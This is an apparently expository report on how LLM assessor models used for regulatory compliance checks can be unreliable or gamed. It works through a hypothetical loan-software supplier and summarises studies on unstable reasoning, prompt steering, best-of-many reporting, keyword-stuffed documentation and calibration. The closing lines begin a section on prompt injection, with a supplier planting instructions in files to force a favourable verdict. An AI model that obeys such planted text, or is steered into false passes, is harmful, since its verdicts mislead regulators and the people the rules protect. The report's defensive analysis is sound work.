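An assessor model's explanation doesn't establish that it used the rule, because a model can cite the right rule without applying it. Latent Policy Guard is a small model built to check text against policies that the operator supplies. Sadhu and colleagues' audit found that it identified the correct rule in a list 91% to 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with a version that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases, so the verdicts hardly depended on the text of the cited rule.

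Explanations can also vary between runs while the verdict stays the same. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this at Workday, a human-resources software company. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 fictional employees. The same four models then checked each text against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed within a word limit or had a constructive tone. Every model assessed every text 90 times, giving a justification and an answer to each question. To keep the answers as consistent as possible, Shergadwala set the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero.

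*Verdict stability* is the share of runs that give the same answer. *Reasoning stability* is the share that give the same reason. To calculate it, software pulls the core of each justification, which may be a number, a quotation or a short claim. It then groups the ones that mean the same thing and divides the size of the largest group by the number of runs:

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group of matching reasons ÷ all runs

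Suppose a model checks one review 20 times against a 200-word limit and passes it every time. Its count is 185 words in five runs, 192 in four, and a different number in each of the other eleven. Verdict stability is 100%, but reasoning stability is 25%, because the most common count appears in only 5 of the 20 runs.

Average verdict stability in the experiment was above 99% for both kinds of text. Reasoning stability depended heavily on the question:

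| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Does the review repeat the employee's strengths word for word? | 98% |

The models were most consistent when the evidence was a specific phrase they could find in the text. Low consistency on questions of tone is not necessarily a problem, because a motivating statement may contain several good examples and the model can cite a different one each time. But a text has only one word count, so if a model gives 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, at least one count is wrong.

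A wrong count can still lead to a correct verdict. A 120-word review is within a 200-word limit whether the model's count is 110 or 135. An error of the same size could wrongly fail a 198-word review or wrongly pass a 205-word one. Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the experiment does not show how many were wrong. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are also well behind current ones, which may count better.

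The main damage is to the *audit trail*, the record that lets others check how an assessor reached a decision. Shergadwala suspects that the models settle on "yes" and then invent evidence for it, which produces a "corrupted" audit trail. The experiment cannot confirm that order, and the required format put the justification before the answer. Either way, a reviewer who receives one report sees one precise number and cannot tell that other runs produced different ones. A verdict that flipped between pass and fail would at least alert the operator, but when the verdict stays the same, the operator may take the agreement between runs as proof that the model checked the evidence properly.

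Because the reasons vary between runs, a dishonest operator can also file the run with the most convincing explanation, even if every run passes the product. For questions that involve counting, ordinary code gives the same exact answer every time, which removes this choice.

### Testing Veldmark's pass

Suppose an outside auditor runs Veldmark's documentation through an assessor model and gets a pass on Article 14. The auditor can repeat the assessment three times, once without the article, once with the Act's record-keeping article in its place, and once with a reversed version that forbids any means of stopping the system. The reversed version is the most informative because documentation that satisfies Article 14 should fail it. If the model passes Veldmark on that version too, the verdict probably rests on the general impression the documentation makes, including its claim that "qualified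 staff review every recommendation". Veldmark could strengthen that impression without giving loan officers any more control.

If the verdict does change, the auditor knows only that the model responds to the rule. The pass could still be false if Veldmark's file leaves out the support desk.

The auditor should also compare the reasons given in each run. If Veldmark passes in all 20 runs, but the reason is the staff review in nine, the officers' ability to override a recommendation in six, and a training course in five, reasoning stability is 45%. These reasons could all be true, so the variation alone does not discredit the pass. The auditor can check all three at the bank, where a loan officer could explain that an override needs a manager's approval.

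Numbers need stricter treatment. If the auditor asks whether the system's log shows at least 100 overrides in the last quarter, one run might report 131 and another 158. Both figures support a pass, but at least one is wrong. If the auditor files the report with 158 and a regulator later counts 112, the answer is still yes, but the regulator has good reason to doubt every other figure in the report.

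## How the wording of the instructions changes the verdict

An assessor model can change its verdict in response to the wording around a rule, even if it barely reacts when someone reverses the rule itself. *Prompt steering* means changing a verdict by rewording the model's instructions while the facts stay the same. The risk is greatest when a company assesses itself. If Veldmark ran its own assessment, it could ask for charitable scoring, phrase the question so that a pass is the easier answer, or try several models and keep the result it liked best, all without changing its technical documentation.

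### Strict and charitable instructions

The most direct evidence on tone comes from AIReg-Bench, in which Marino and colleagues reran GPT-4o with three altered prompts. One asked for "critical" scores that were "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair". Another left out the sentences about tone, and the third gave the number of the AI Act article instead of its text.

| Prompt | Average gap | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average error |
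|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.458 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.558 |
| No tone instruction | +0.492 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.575 |
| Harsh | +0.125 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.642 |
| No article text | +0.583 | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.717 |

The average error ignores the direction of each gap, so lower is better.

The harsh wording lowered GPT-4o's scores by a third of a point on average, which removed most of its leniency, but the other three measures got worse. If the model had marked every excerpt down by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same and the rank correlation would hardly have changed. The published figures imply that overscoring fell from 0.51 to 0.38 points per excerpt, while underscoring rose from 0.05 to 0.26. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from the increase in underscoring.

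An operator who wants a pass would instead ask the judge to be lenient. Marino and colleagues did not test this, but *SLMJury* (2026) did, using small models that judged whether solutions to problems were correct. When told to give partial credit and overlook minor errors, Llama-3.1-8B began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning, and its performance fell by 10.2%. It was in effect judging whether the attempt was reasonable rather than whether the answer was correct. This would help Veldmark, whose file describes a reasonable-sounding attempt at human oversight. Strict wording also caused errors. Under it, Phi-4-mini, when given room to reason at length, rejected solutions it would otherwise have correctly accepted. The two best judges changed very little under any of six such personas, so even a fairly small model can resist a change of tone when the answers are clearly right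 or wrong.

Compliance rules leave more room for judgment. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They tested four inexpensive models of the kind companies use for bulk checking, along with the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model judged 200 cases under a strict policy and again under a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy might prohibit "any violation", and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations".

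Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe. These models responded to the policy text, unlike many of the older models that Sadhu and colleagues tested. Using a more capable model does not prevent this kind of steering, because the model becomes lenient by following its instructions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all toward safe.

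The amount of detail in a prompt can also change how strict a model is, even if the prompt never mentions strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions. Given the correct answers, the models marked 96.5% of the items correctly on average. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct, the equivalent of a false pass. With a long prompt that set out principles, a procedure and examples, the share was 52.4%.

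Errors were so rare that the difference amounts to roughly 17 false passes per 600 answers versus 11. It could matter more in compliance work, where there is no answer key and models make more mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because the extra detail did not improve accuracy. That advice fits tasks in which false passes and false failures do equal harm, but in an audit a false pass usually does more.

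### The form of the question

An operator can also reword the question without changing the standard. "Does this system comply?" and "Does this system fail to comply?" require the same judgment, but "yes" means a pass for the first question and a fail for the second.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, measured the effect of such changes on 23 models. They used 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether someone should steal to pay for medical care. Each proposal came in four forms, including "they should do it" and "they should not do it", and each model agreed or disagreed with each form 30 times. Disagreeing with "they should not do it" counted as endorsing the action. The researchers then calculated an index for each model and dilemma:

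index = highest endorsement rate across the four forms − lowest endorsement rate

If a model endorses the theft in 30% of runs under one form and 80% under another, its index is 0.5. The average was 0.52. Scores ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for a small open model, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the effect.

The average of 0.52 probably overstates the effect of plain negation on the larger commercial models. The American ones endorsed the action 25% of the time under "should" and 40% under "should not", and the Chinese ones 31% and 27%. The small open models had a much larger gap, at 29% and 80%. Opposite shifts on different dilemmas may cancel out in these averages. Still, part of the index comes from two conditional forms ("the goal, even if it takes the action" and "not the goal, if it takes the action") that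 many readers would not consider equivalent to the others. A person who thinks an action is optional can also consistently disagree with both "should" and "should not". Elkins and Chun accept that the forms may have different implications.

Legal questions are a closer parallel. Some American judges have asked chatbots what a disputed word ordinarily means, such as whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 138 insurance claims, using 15 models and nine phrasings of each question. A model gave the same judgment under all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Asking one large Llama model whether it agreed that a claim was "not covered", instead of "covered", changed the share of claims it judged to be covered by 46 percentage points.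 Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

Current assessor models should do better than 9 in 2,070. The researchers deliberately included models with little or no training beyond predicting text, including the long-obsolete GPT-2. Six of the 15 models gave almost the same answer to every claim, and a model that always answers "yes" reverses its judgment whenever the question is negated. GPT-4, probably the most capable model tested, gave the same judgment under all nine phrasings on only 5 claims, but under at least eight of them on 68 claims, about half the total. Its answers shifted most when it was asked whether it disagreed that the claim was not covered. An honest assessor would have no reason to use such a convoluted question, and a reviewer who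 saw it in a prompt would probably ask why it was there.

Naming an answer in the question can have a similar effect. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions about law and three other fields. The questions mentioned either the correct answer or a wrong one. A model could have high average accuracy but almost no consistency across framings.

Reviewers will find it harder to spot a change that looks like ordinary editing. Weng and colleagues had three people certify that each rewritten policy meant the same as the original, and subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a model runs the same prompt again. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front still changed 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond its normal variation. Adding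 irrelevant details, such as a version number or a note about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts in the tested models, mostly toward "unsafe".

In a much smaller experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. The preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Changing the *burden of proof*, meaning which side has to establish its case, changes the question the model has to answer. Suppose Veldmark's file never mentions how a bank can halt the system. A model told to pass the product unless the file shows a breach should pass it, while a model told to pass it only if the file shows compliance should fail it. Both verdicts follow the instructions correctly, so testing the model's accuracy would reveal no problem. Weng and colleagues tested a related change by rewriting the policy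 to put the conditions for a "safe" verdict first, which also made "safe" more of a default. This shifted verdicts significantly toward "safe" in three of the four smaller models.

### The choice of model, settings and run

An operator can publish a neutral prompt and still influence the result by choosing the model. On AIReg-Bench, the most lenient model scored the same documents almost one point higher on average than the strictest, a difference about three times as large as the effect of the harsh wording on GPT-4o.

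Recent models differ just as sharply in the direction of their errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked separately at 124 answers on which at least 90% of the configurations, but not all, agreed. On these, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. A related Gemini model had written the answers, so a bias toward its own model family may partly explain Gemini's errors. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two configurations that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. The disagreement rates are more reliable than the accuracy figures, because the researchers partly used the models' own consensus to decide which verdicts were correct.

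Settings mattered less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing the amount of reasoning a model did before answering had no significant effect on accuracy or on the direction of errors. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used that setting to ask leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real court cases. When given exactly the same text again, the models sometimes changed which party they said should win.

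### Reporting the best of several runs

*Selective reporting* means running an assessment several times, or in several ways, and showing only a favourable result. It can turn a fairly reliable assessor into an unreliable one. Call each combination of prompt, model and settings a *configuration*, and suppose that each configuration passes a non-compliant product with probability 0.1. If the results are independent, the chance that ten configurations all fail the product is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. Therefore:

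chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If a method has a 10% error rate, an operator who stops at the first pass and files it has a 65% chance of getting a false pass.

Rerunning an identical prompt usually helps the operator much less, because the results are not independent. An average pass rate of 10% may mean that every product has a 10% chance of passing on every run, or that the model always passes the same tenth of the products and fails the rest. The table compares three ways a model could pass an average of 10 out of 100 non-compliant products per run.

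| How the model treats the 100 products | Passes per run, on average | Products with at least one pass in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 always pass, 90 never pass | 10 | 10 |
| 5 always pass, 10 pass half the time, 85 never pass | 10 | 15 |
| Each product has a 10% chance on every run | 10 | 65 |

Real models are closer to the first two rows. In the third row, two runs on the same product would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Weng and colleagues found disagreement between identical runs in only 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs, and Shergadwala's models were even more stable. Repetition therefore helps mainly with borderline products, whose verdicts may change on almost any run, and not with products that the model fails every time.

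Changing the prompt or the model gives the operator more results to choose from, because a product that always fails under one configuration may pass under another. In Weng and colleagues' study, changing the wording flipped mostly different cases for each model. For any two models, fewer than 20% of the cases that flipped in either one flipped in both. But configurations are not fully independent, because models share some errors and a blatant breach may fail under every configuration.

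Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much a search across configurations can achieve. They used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. One such task is labelling whether a political manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

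Baumann and colleagues distinguish between *risk*, the chance that an honest researcher who picks one reasonable configuration at random reaches a wrong conclusion, and *feasibility*, whether a dishonest researcher who can try every configuration could find at least one that gives a particular wrong conclusion. When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, labels from the seven best models wrongly showed one about 27% of the time on average. A researcher free to choose among those models and their prompts could manufacture a difference for 69.7% of such hypotheses, rising to 94.4% with all 18 models.

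These results also show that the configurations are far from independent. The seven best models and their prompts gave at least 35 configurations per task. If each had an independent 27% chance of producing a false finding, at least one would have done so in practically every case, but the actual figure was 69.7%. Searching through the configurations still raised the rate of false findings to about two and a half times the rate expected from an honest choice.

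The percentages from Baumann and colleagues' study do not carry over directly to compliance verdicts. In the study, small changes across hundreds or thousands of labels could add up to push a result over the threshold for significance, while a verdict on a single product leaves less room for changes to add up. The most vulnerable cases are probably similar, though. Errors were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, and a product near the pass mark is likewise the easiest to push over it. The researchers also warn that if only the final configuration is on record, nobody can tell afterwards whether an analysis was manipulated. They recommend that researchers commit to their configurations in advance and report the results from all of them.

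### When a change of wording is legitimate

A defender of Veldmark could correctly reply that every assessment needs some framing. Even the standard prompt in AIReg-Bench included instructions on tone, and human auditors also get instructions on how strict to be. Laws often leave terms open too. Under Article 14, for example, someone has to decide whether a loan officer who needs a manager's approval can really override a recommendation.

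Leaving a question of interpretation out of the prompt does not keep the assessment neutral. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three trained examiners with 26 models on answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation did not settle how to interpret a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading. A model without guidance may therefore apply one reading consistently without indicating that another exists. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related objection that asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a legal term assumes there is one correct answer.

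The important question is therefore whether a framing is *specification*, which settles what the rule requires, or steering. The checklist that Weng and colleagues used to certify their rewrites helps distinguish the two. Two policies counted as equivalent only if they matched on six points: how binding each duty is, what the policy covers, which exceptions it allows, who has to prove what, which verdict applies by default, and how serious a breach must be.

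If a new wording changes any of the six, the operator has changed the test itself and needs a reason that comes from the law or from the regulator's guidance. If it changes none of them, the verdict should stay the same, so a better verdict cannot be a reason to prefer it. Applied to Veldmark, the distinction looks like this:

| Instruction to the model | Specification or steering? |
|---|---|
| Count an override as available only if the loan officer can use it without approval | Specification, if the operator can justify this reading of Article 14 and applies it to every supplier |
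| Treat anything the file does not mention as compliant | Steering, unless the law or the regulator puts the burden of proof on the assessor |
| Check whether the file describes measures for human oversight | Steering, because a description can exist without a working control |
| The original instructions in different words, adopted because the first version produced a fail | Steering, even if the new wording is perfectly reasonable |

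In the last row, either version of the wording would have been acceptable if chosen before seeing the results. The manipulation is choosing between them afterward. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the wording alone and would need the discarded runs.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to revise a prompt after a fail. Suppose the model failed Veldmark for lacking a physical stop button, a requirement that makes no sense for software that runs on a bank's servers. Correcting that mistake is specification. But the operator should apply the corrected prompt to every product it assessed with the old one, including those that passed, and keep both sets of results. If the operator revisits only Veldmark's verdict, a regulator has good grounds to suspect that it changed the prompt because Veldmark failed, not because the instruction was faulty.

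## Documents written to sound compliant

A supplier that cannot control the assessor model's instructions still writes most of the evidence, and it can choose wording that the model will rate highly. *Keyword stuffing* means adding compliant-sounding phrases to a document without changing the practice it describes. Veldmark could fill its documentation with phrases about effective oversight and human control while loan officers still needed a manager's approval for every override. Unlike concealed text, stuffed text is visible to anyone who opens the file.

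The term "keyword stuffing" comes from web search, where publishers repeated popular search terms to make their pages rank higher. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that the same trick works on language models that label passages as relevant or irrelevant to a query. Many models labelled clearly irrelevant passages as relevant when they contained the query's words. The paper warns that good agreement with human labels can hide this weakness. A test set of documents written in good faith will contain few that are stuffed with keywords.

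Length can have a similar effect. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports that small open-weight models rated passages as less relevant when they were shortened without changing their meaning. Lengthening passages that had low ratings tended to raise those ratings. Switching between active and passive sentences made almost no difference.

### A claim in place of proof

An assessor model that reads only a file can compare the developer's claims with one another, but not with the product. Marino and colleagues warned that developers could "game" assessor models through their documentation. They note that human assessors may also draw on source code and interviews with staff.

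AIReg-Bench prompts the model to disregard claims of compliance. This instruction covers a sentence such as "the system meets Article 14", but it doesn't clearly cover "qualified staff review every recommendation", which reads as a fact about the product. The benchmark can't measure how well the instruction works, because its excerpts were not meant to contain claims of compliance.

Software security offers a better way to measure how readily models accept reassurance, because researchers can check claims against the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, and others falsely stated that an existing check was missing.

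DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. In a later round with seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. The models usually found the check that a false alarm said was missing, whereas an assurance could lead them to stop checking. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false assurances.

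When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was capable of checking them. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the drop for deepseek-chat was only 6 points on a fresh set of code and not statistically significant. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. But these models could at least check the claims against the code, while a model reading Veldmark's file has nothing comparable to check the staff review against.

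More capable models can make the same mistake. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The models received the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some runs they also received a line from an amendment record, which wrongly listed the old standard as "in force" because the researchers had deleted the entry for its replacement.

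| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught when the record said "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the same line appeared as an unverified note, the first three models again caught most of the problems they had missed, but they also resumed raising false alarms about documents that were still valid. A statement's apparent authority therefore affected how much these models relied on it. The record in this experiment looked like a reference source rather than a supplier's own claim, so the figures may overstate how far a model would trust Veldmark. A supplier may also gain by presenting its claims as official records.

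### Why broad principles are more exposed

Some rules require one identifiable thing, such as a fee stated as an annual percentage. A model can look for the figure, and reassuring prose can't replace it. No single sentence can show that a firm meets a principle such as "deliver good outcomes", so the model has to form an overall impression, which each added reassurance can improve. *PReMISE*, a paper on grading criteria for models, makes the similar point that vague criteria can reward polished answers that invent facts.

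Compliance with broad principles also tends to depend on facts outside the document. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act in good faith towards ordinary customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A reviewer can't tell from an advertisement alone whether its readers could afford to lose their money.

A specific rule doesn't prevent deception, because Veldmark could falsely claim to have a stop button. But someone can test that claim by asking to see the button. A claim to have "a strong culture of oversight" is much harder to disprove.

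### Principle-Bench

Dipankar Sarkar's *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* introduces Principle-Bench, the most direct test of keyword stuffing under financial regulation. It contains 168 scenarios about promotions of cryptoassets (digital assets such as bitcoin). The scenarios fall under two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA): the requirement that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the Consumer Duty. The FCA's guidance on cryptoasset promotions tells authorised firms to consider both.

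| Kind of scenario | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Accuracy on ordinary promotions |
| Paraphrased | 30 | Whether accuracy survives a change of wording |
| Keyword-stuffed | 28 | Whether added phrases reverse the verdict |
| Boundary | 10 | Behaviour close to the pass mark |

An open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, gpt-oss:120b, wrote the scenarios from Sarkar's summaries of FCA material. Sarkar told the model which verdict each scenario should deserve and used that verdict as the correct answer. For the stuffed cases, the model added at least three phrases that pointed toward the wrong verdict, without changing the substance. Its safety training led it to refuse 2 of the 30 planned cases, leaving 28.

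The same model then acted as the main judge. It handled paraphrases well, but stuffing had very different effects under the two principles:

| Accuracy | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Original promotions | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Keyword-stuffed promotions | 0.92 | 0.27 |

Sarkar attributes the contrast to the kind of phrase added. The Consumer Duty phrases were short factual statements, such as that customers could bear a loss, and the judge gave them too much weight. The phrases for the other principle were general judgments about the promotion itself, and they had less effect. Both principles are broad, so breadth alone can't explain the result. A reader can often tell from a promotion whether it is unclear, but can't check its statements about customers from the text.

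Simpler programs were not a good alternative. One that counted key phrases got every stuffed case wrong under "fair, clear and not misleading". Three programs that measured overall similarity to example texts did better than the judge on stuffed Consumer Duty cases, at 0.67, because the added phrases barely affected their results. However, they did no better than chance on ordinary promotions.

### What lies behind the 47-point fall

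The fall from 0.74 to 0.27 is based on very few cases. Sarkar does not state how many stuffed cases each principle had, but if the judge returned a usable verdict on all 28, the only split that fits both accuracy figures is 4 correct out of 15 for Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 for the other principle. With only 15 cases, the judge's true accuracy on Consumer Duty could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The difference between the principles is more certain, since a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance.

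The starting figure may also exaggerate the effect of stuffing. The published accuracy and F1 score together imply that nearly all of the judge's errors on ordinary Consumer Duty promotions were of one kind, but they don't show whether those were false passes or false failures. If they were false passes, the judge was already passing about half of the non-compliant promotions before stuffing. In that case, stuffing lowered its accuracy on non-compliant promotions from roughly a half to a quarter, a serious drop but much smaller than 47 points.

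Sarkar also assigned the labels alone, with no outside expert to check them. Sarkar fixed the marking criteria before scoring anything, so they couldn't have been adjusted to suit the results, but this doesn't show that an FCA specialist would agree with the labels. An outside check matters most for the stuffed cases, because adding a sentence about customers' ability to bear losses changes what a reader learns from the promotion. The promotion remains non-compliant only if that sentence is empty or false. A judge that took the sentence at face value might reasonably have found less to object to.

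The judge was also at an unusual disadvantage because the stuffed promotions repeated phrases from its own prompt, which included a full set of example phrases of good and bad practice. The experiment therefore resembles an assessment in which the supplier has already seen the examples. This is realistic when a regulator publishes them, but if the prompt were confidential, the supplier would have to guess which phrases it contained.

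To find out whether the fault lay with the judge or the scenarios, Sarkar ran a second model, kimi-k2.6, from another developer. The two judges agreed very little on the stuffed Consumer Duty cases (kappa 0.16), and Sarkar concluded that the weakness was in the model. But low agreement shows only that the judges differed, which could happen whether the second judge was accurate or made different mistakes from the first. The conclusion depends on whether the second judge was right, and the paper does not report its accuracy.

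| | Second judge resists stuffing | Second judge is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 3 | 10 |
| Both judges fail | 4 | 1 |
| Only the first judge passes | 8 | 1 |
| Only the second judge passes | 0 | 3 |
| Second judge's correct verdicts | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Kappa is almost the same in both columns, although the second judge is mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other. Even a high score for kimi-k2.6 would need careful interpretation, because in Liu and Gao's experiment it called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes and correctly cleared only 22% of the repaired ones. A judge that fails nearly everything will also fail stuffed documents, even if it doesn't detect the stuffing. The two judges had also agreed only moderately on the original Consumer Duty promotions, with a kappa of 0.49, so stuffing did not cause all of the disagreement.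 Any panel of different models would have the same problem, because their disagreement doesn't show which one to trust.

### Calibration

An operator might try to catch stuffed documents by having a person review the model's least confident verdicts. This works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the documents to which it gives a 70% chance of compliance should comply.

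The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Software sorts verdicts into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average probability and the actual rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of cases × gap between stated and actual rate)

Suppose a model gives each of ten documents a 90% chance of complying, and six comply. It gives each of another ten a 20% chance, and one complies. The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.2.

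The main judge in Principle-Bench started slightly worse than this, with an error of 0.22 to 0.27. Sarkar applied *Platt scaling*, which uses cases with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into more accurate probabilities. With only 20 such cases, the error on other original promotions fell to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.10 for the Consumer Duty.

That correction would not protect against stuffing. The curve converts equal raw scores into equal probabilities, so if stuffing raises a bad promotion's score to that of a good one, both will look equally likely to comply. The published calibration errors also cover only ordinary promotions.

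A model's raw confidence may not reveal its errors either. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, one small Gemma model had an average confidence of 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. To save money, one system in Principle-Bench first assessed each promotion with the program that counted key phrases, and used the language model only when that program's confidence was low. This system got every stuffed case wrong under "fair, clear and not misleading", because the program had high confidence in its wrong answers and the language model was never used. The language model on its own got nearly all of them right.

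### Writing style

A supplier might also get a better verdict without adding any claims, by writing in a style the model rates more highly. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles imitating writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

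On 1,000 complaints held back for the main test, complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status writers received slightly more generous remedies. No gap between groups in how often they received money exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions varied more. When GPT-5-mini judged two versions of the same complaint, it made different decisions about money 6.3% of the time. For 22.9% of complaints, its decision about money varied across the 36 styles. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 3.8% and 14.6%.

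Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, and one found a material change in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions were almost as unstable as before. The two models agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but both flagged so few that chance alone would have produced most of that agreement, and their kappa was 0.16.

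These results give a supplier little reason to adopt any particular style, because the average advantage is so small. A supplier that can run the assessor model itself has more reason to experiment, because it can try dozens of versions and submit the one that passes. Without access to the model, it wouldn't know which version to choose. Style also mattered far less than facts. Adding or removing evidence of a mistake by the bank moved the three systems' decisions 49 to 387 times as much as their largest style gap. The complaints are only a rough guide to technical documentation, which is longer and usually comes from professional writers.

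Priest tried rewriting every document in one neutral style before assessment, with GPT-4o-mini. The gaps linked to education and social class fell by about 90%, but individual decisions did not become measurably more stable, probably because each neutral rewrite also changed the wording.

### Good drafting and gaming

Regulators want clear documentation, so Veldmark is entitled to hire a good technical writer and arrange its file under the headings of Article 14. An honest supplier with a poorly organised file might fail only because the model missed the relevant passage, and better drafting would correct that false fail. An operator that marked down every polished document would penalise honest suppliers for writing clearly.

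An assessor can separate ordinary drafting from stuffing a document with compliant-sounding language by asking whether a sentence would have to change if the product changed. "A loan officer can override a recommendation once a manager approves" would become false if Veldmark removed the override. Veldmark could still keep a statement that it is committed to human control, so the assessor learns nothing about the software from that statement and should give it no weight, whether the supplier wrote it out of habit or to get a pass.

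This test doesn't catch every misleading document. If Veldmark wrote only that loan officers "can override a recommendation", the sentence would be specific and arguably true, but it would hide the most important weakness by leaving out the manager's approval. The claim that qualified staff review every recommendation is also specific, but Veldmark needs evidence for it, such as a log of completed reviews. UK rules on cryptoassets apply the same principle. The law firm Reed Smith (2023) notes that a promotion claiming that an asset is stable or backed by something of value should disclose the evidence as well as the risks.

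### How human assessors fare

Reassuring paperwork can mislead human assessors too. *The Governance Illusion*, a blog post on corporate governance, cites Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had come to produce "auditable images of performance" detached from how organisations work. Tsepaev (2026), an executive at a financial firm, writes that the FCA has moved away from relying on paperwork and now uses the Consumer Duty to test whether pricing and distribution give customers fair value.

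People seem better at ignoring crude stuffing. The irrelevant passages that fooled models in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* were obviously irrelevant to a human reader. Subtler compliance documents are a harder test, and Principle-Bench had no human assessors to compare with its judges. A lawyer who saw only Veldmark's file might well believe the sentence about qualified staff. The lawyer's main advantage is that they can ask who these staff are and when they last rejected a recommendation, then ask a loan officer at the bank the same questions.

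## Hidden instructions in submitted material

*Prompt injection* is the use of text in the submitted material that is intended to make the model treat it as an instruction instead of as evidence. For example, a supplier might insert an instruction to return a favourable verdict whatever else the file contains. Keyword stuffing makes the evidence look better than it is, but it doesn't try to change the model's task.

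### Why injection is possible

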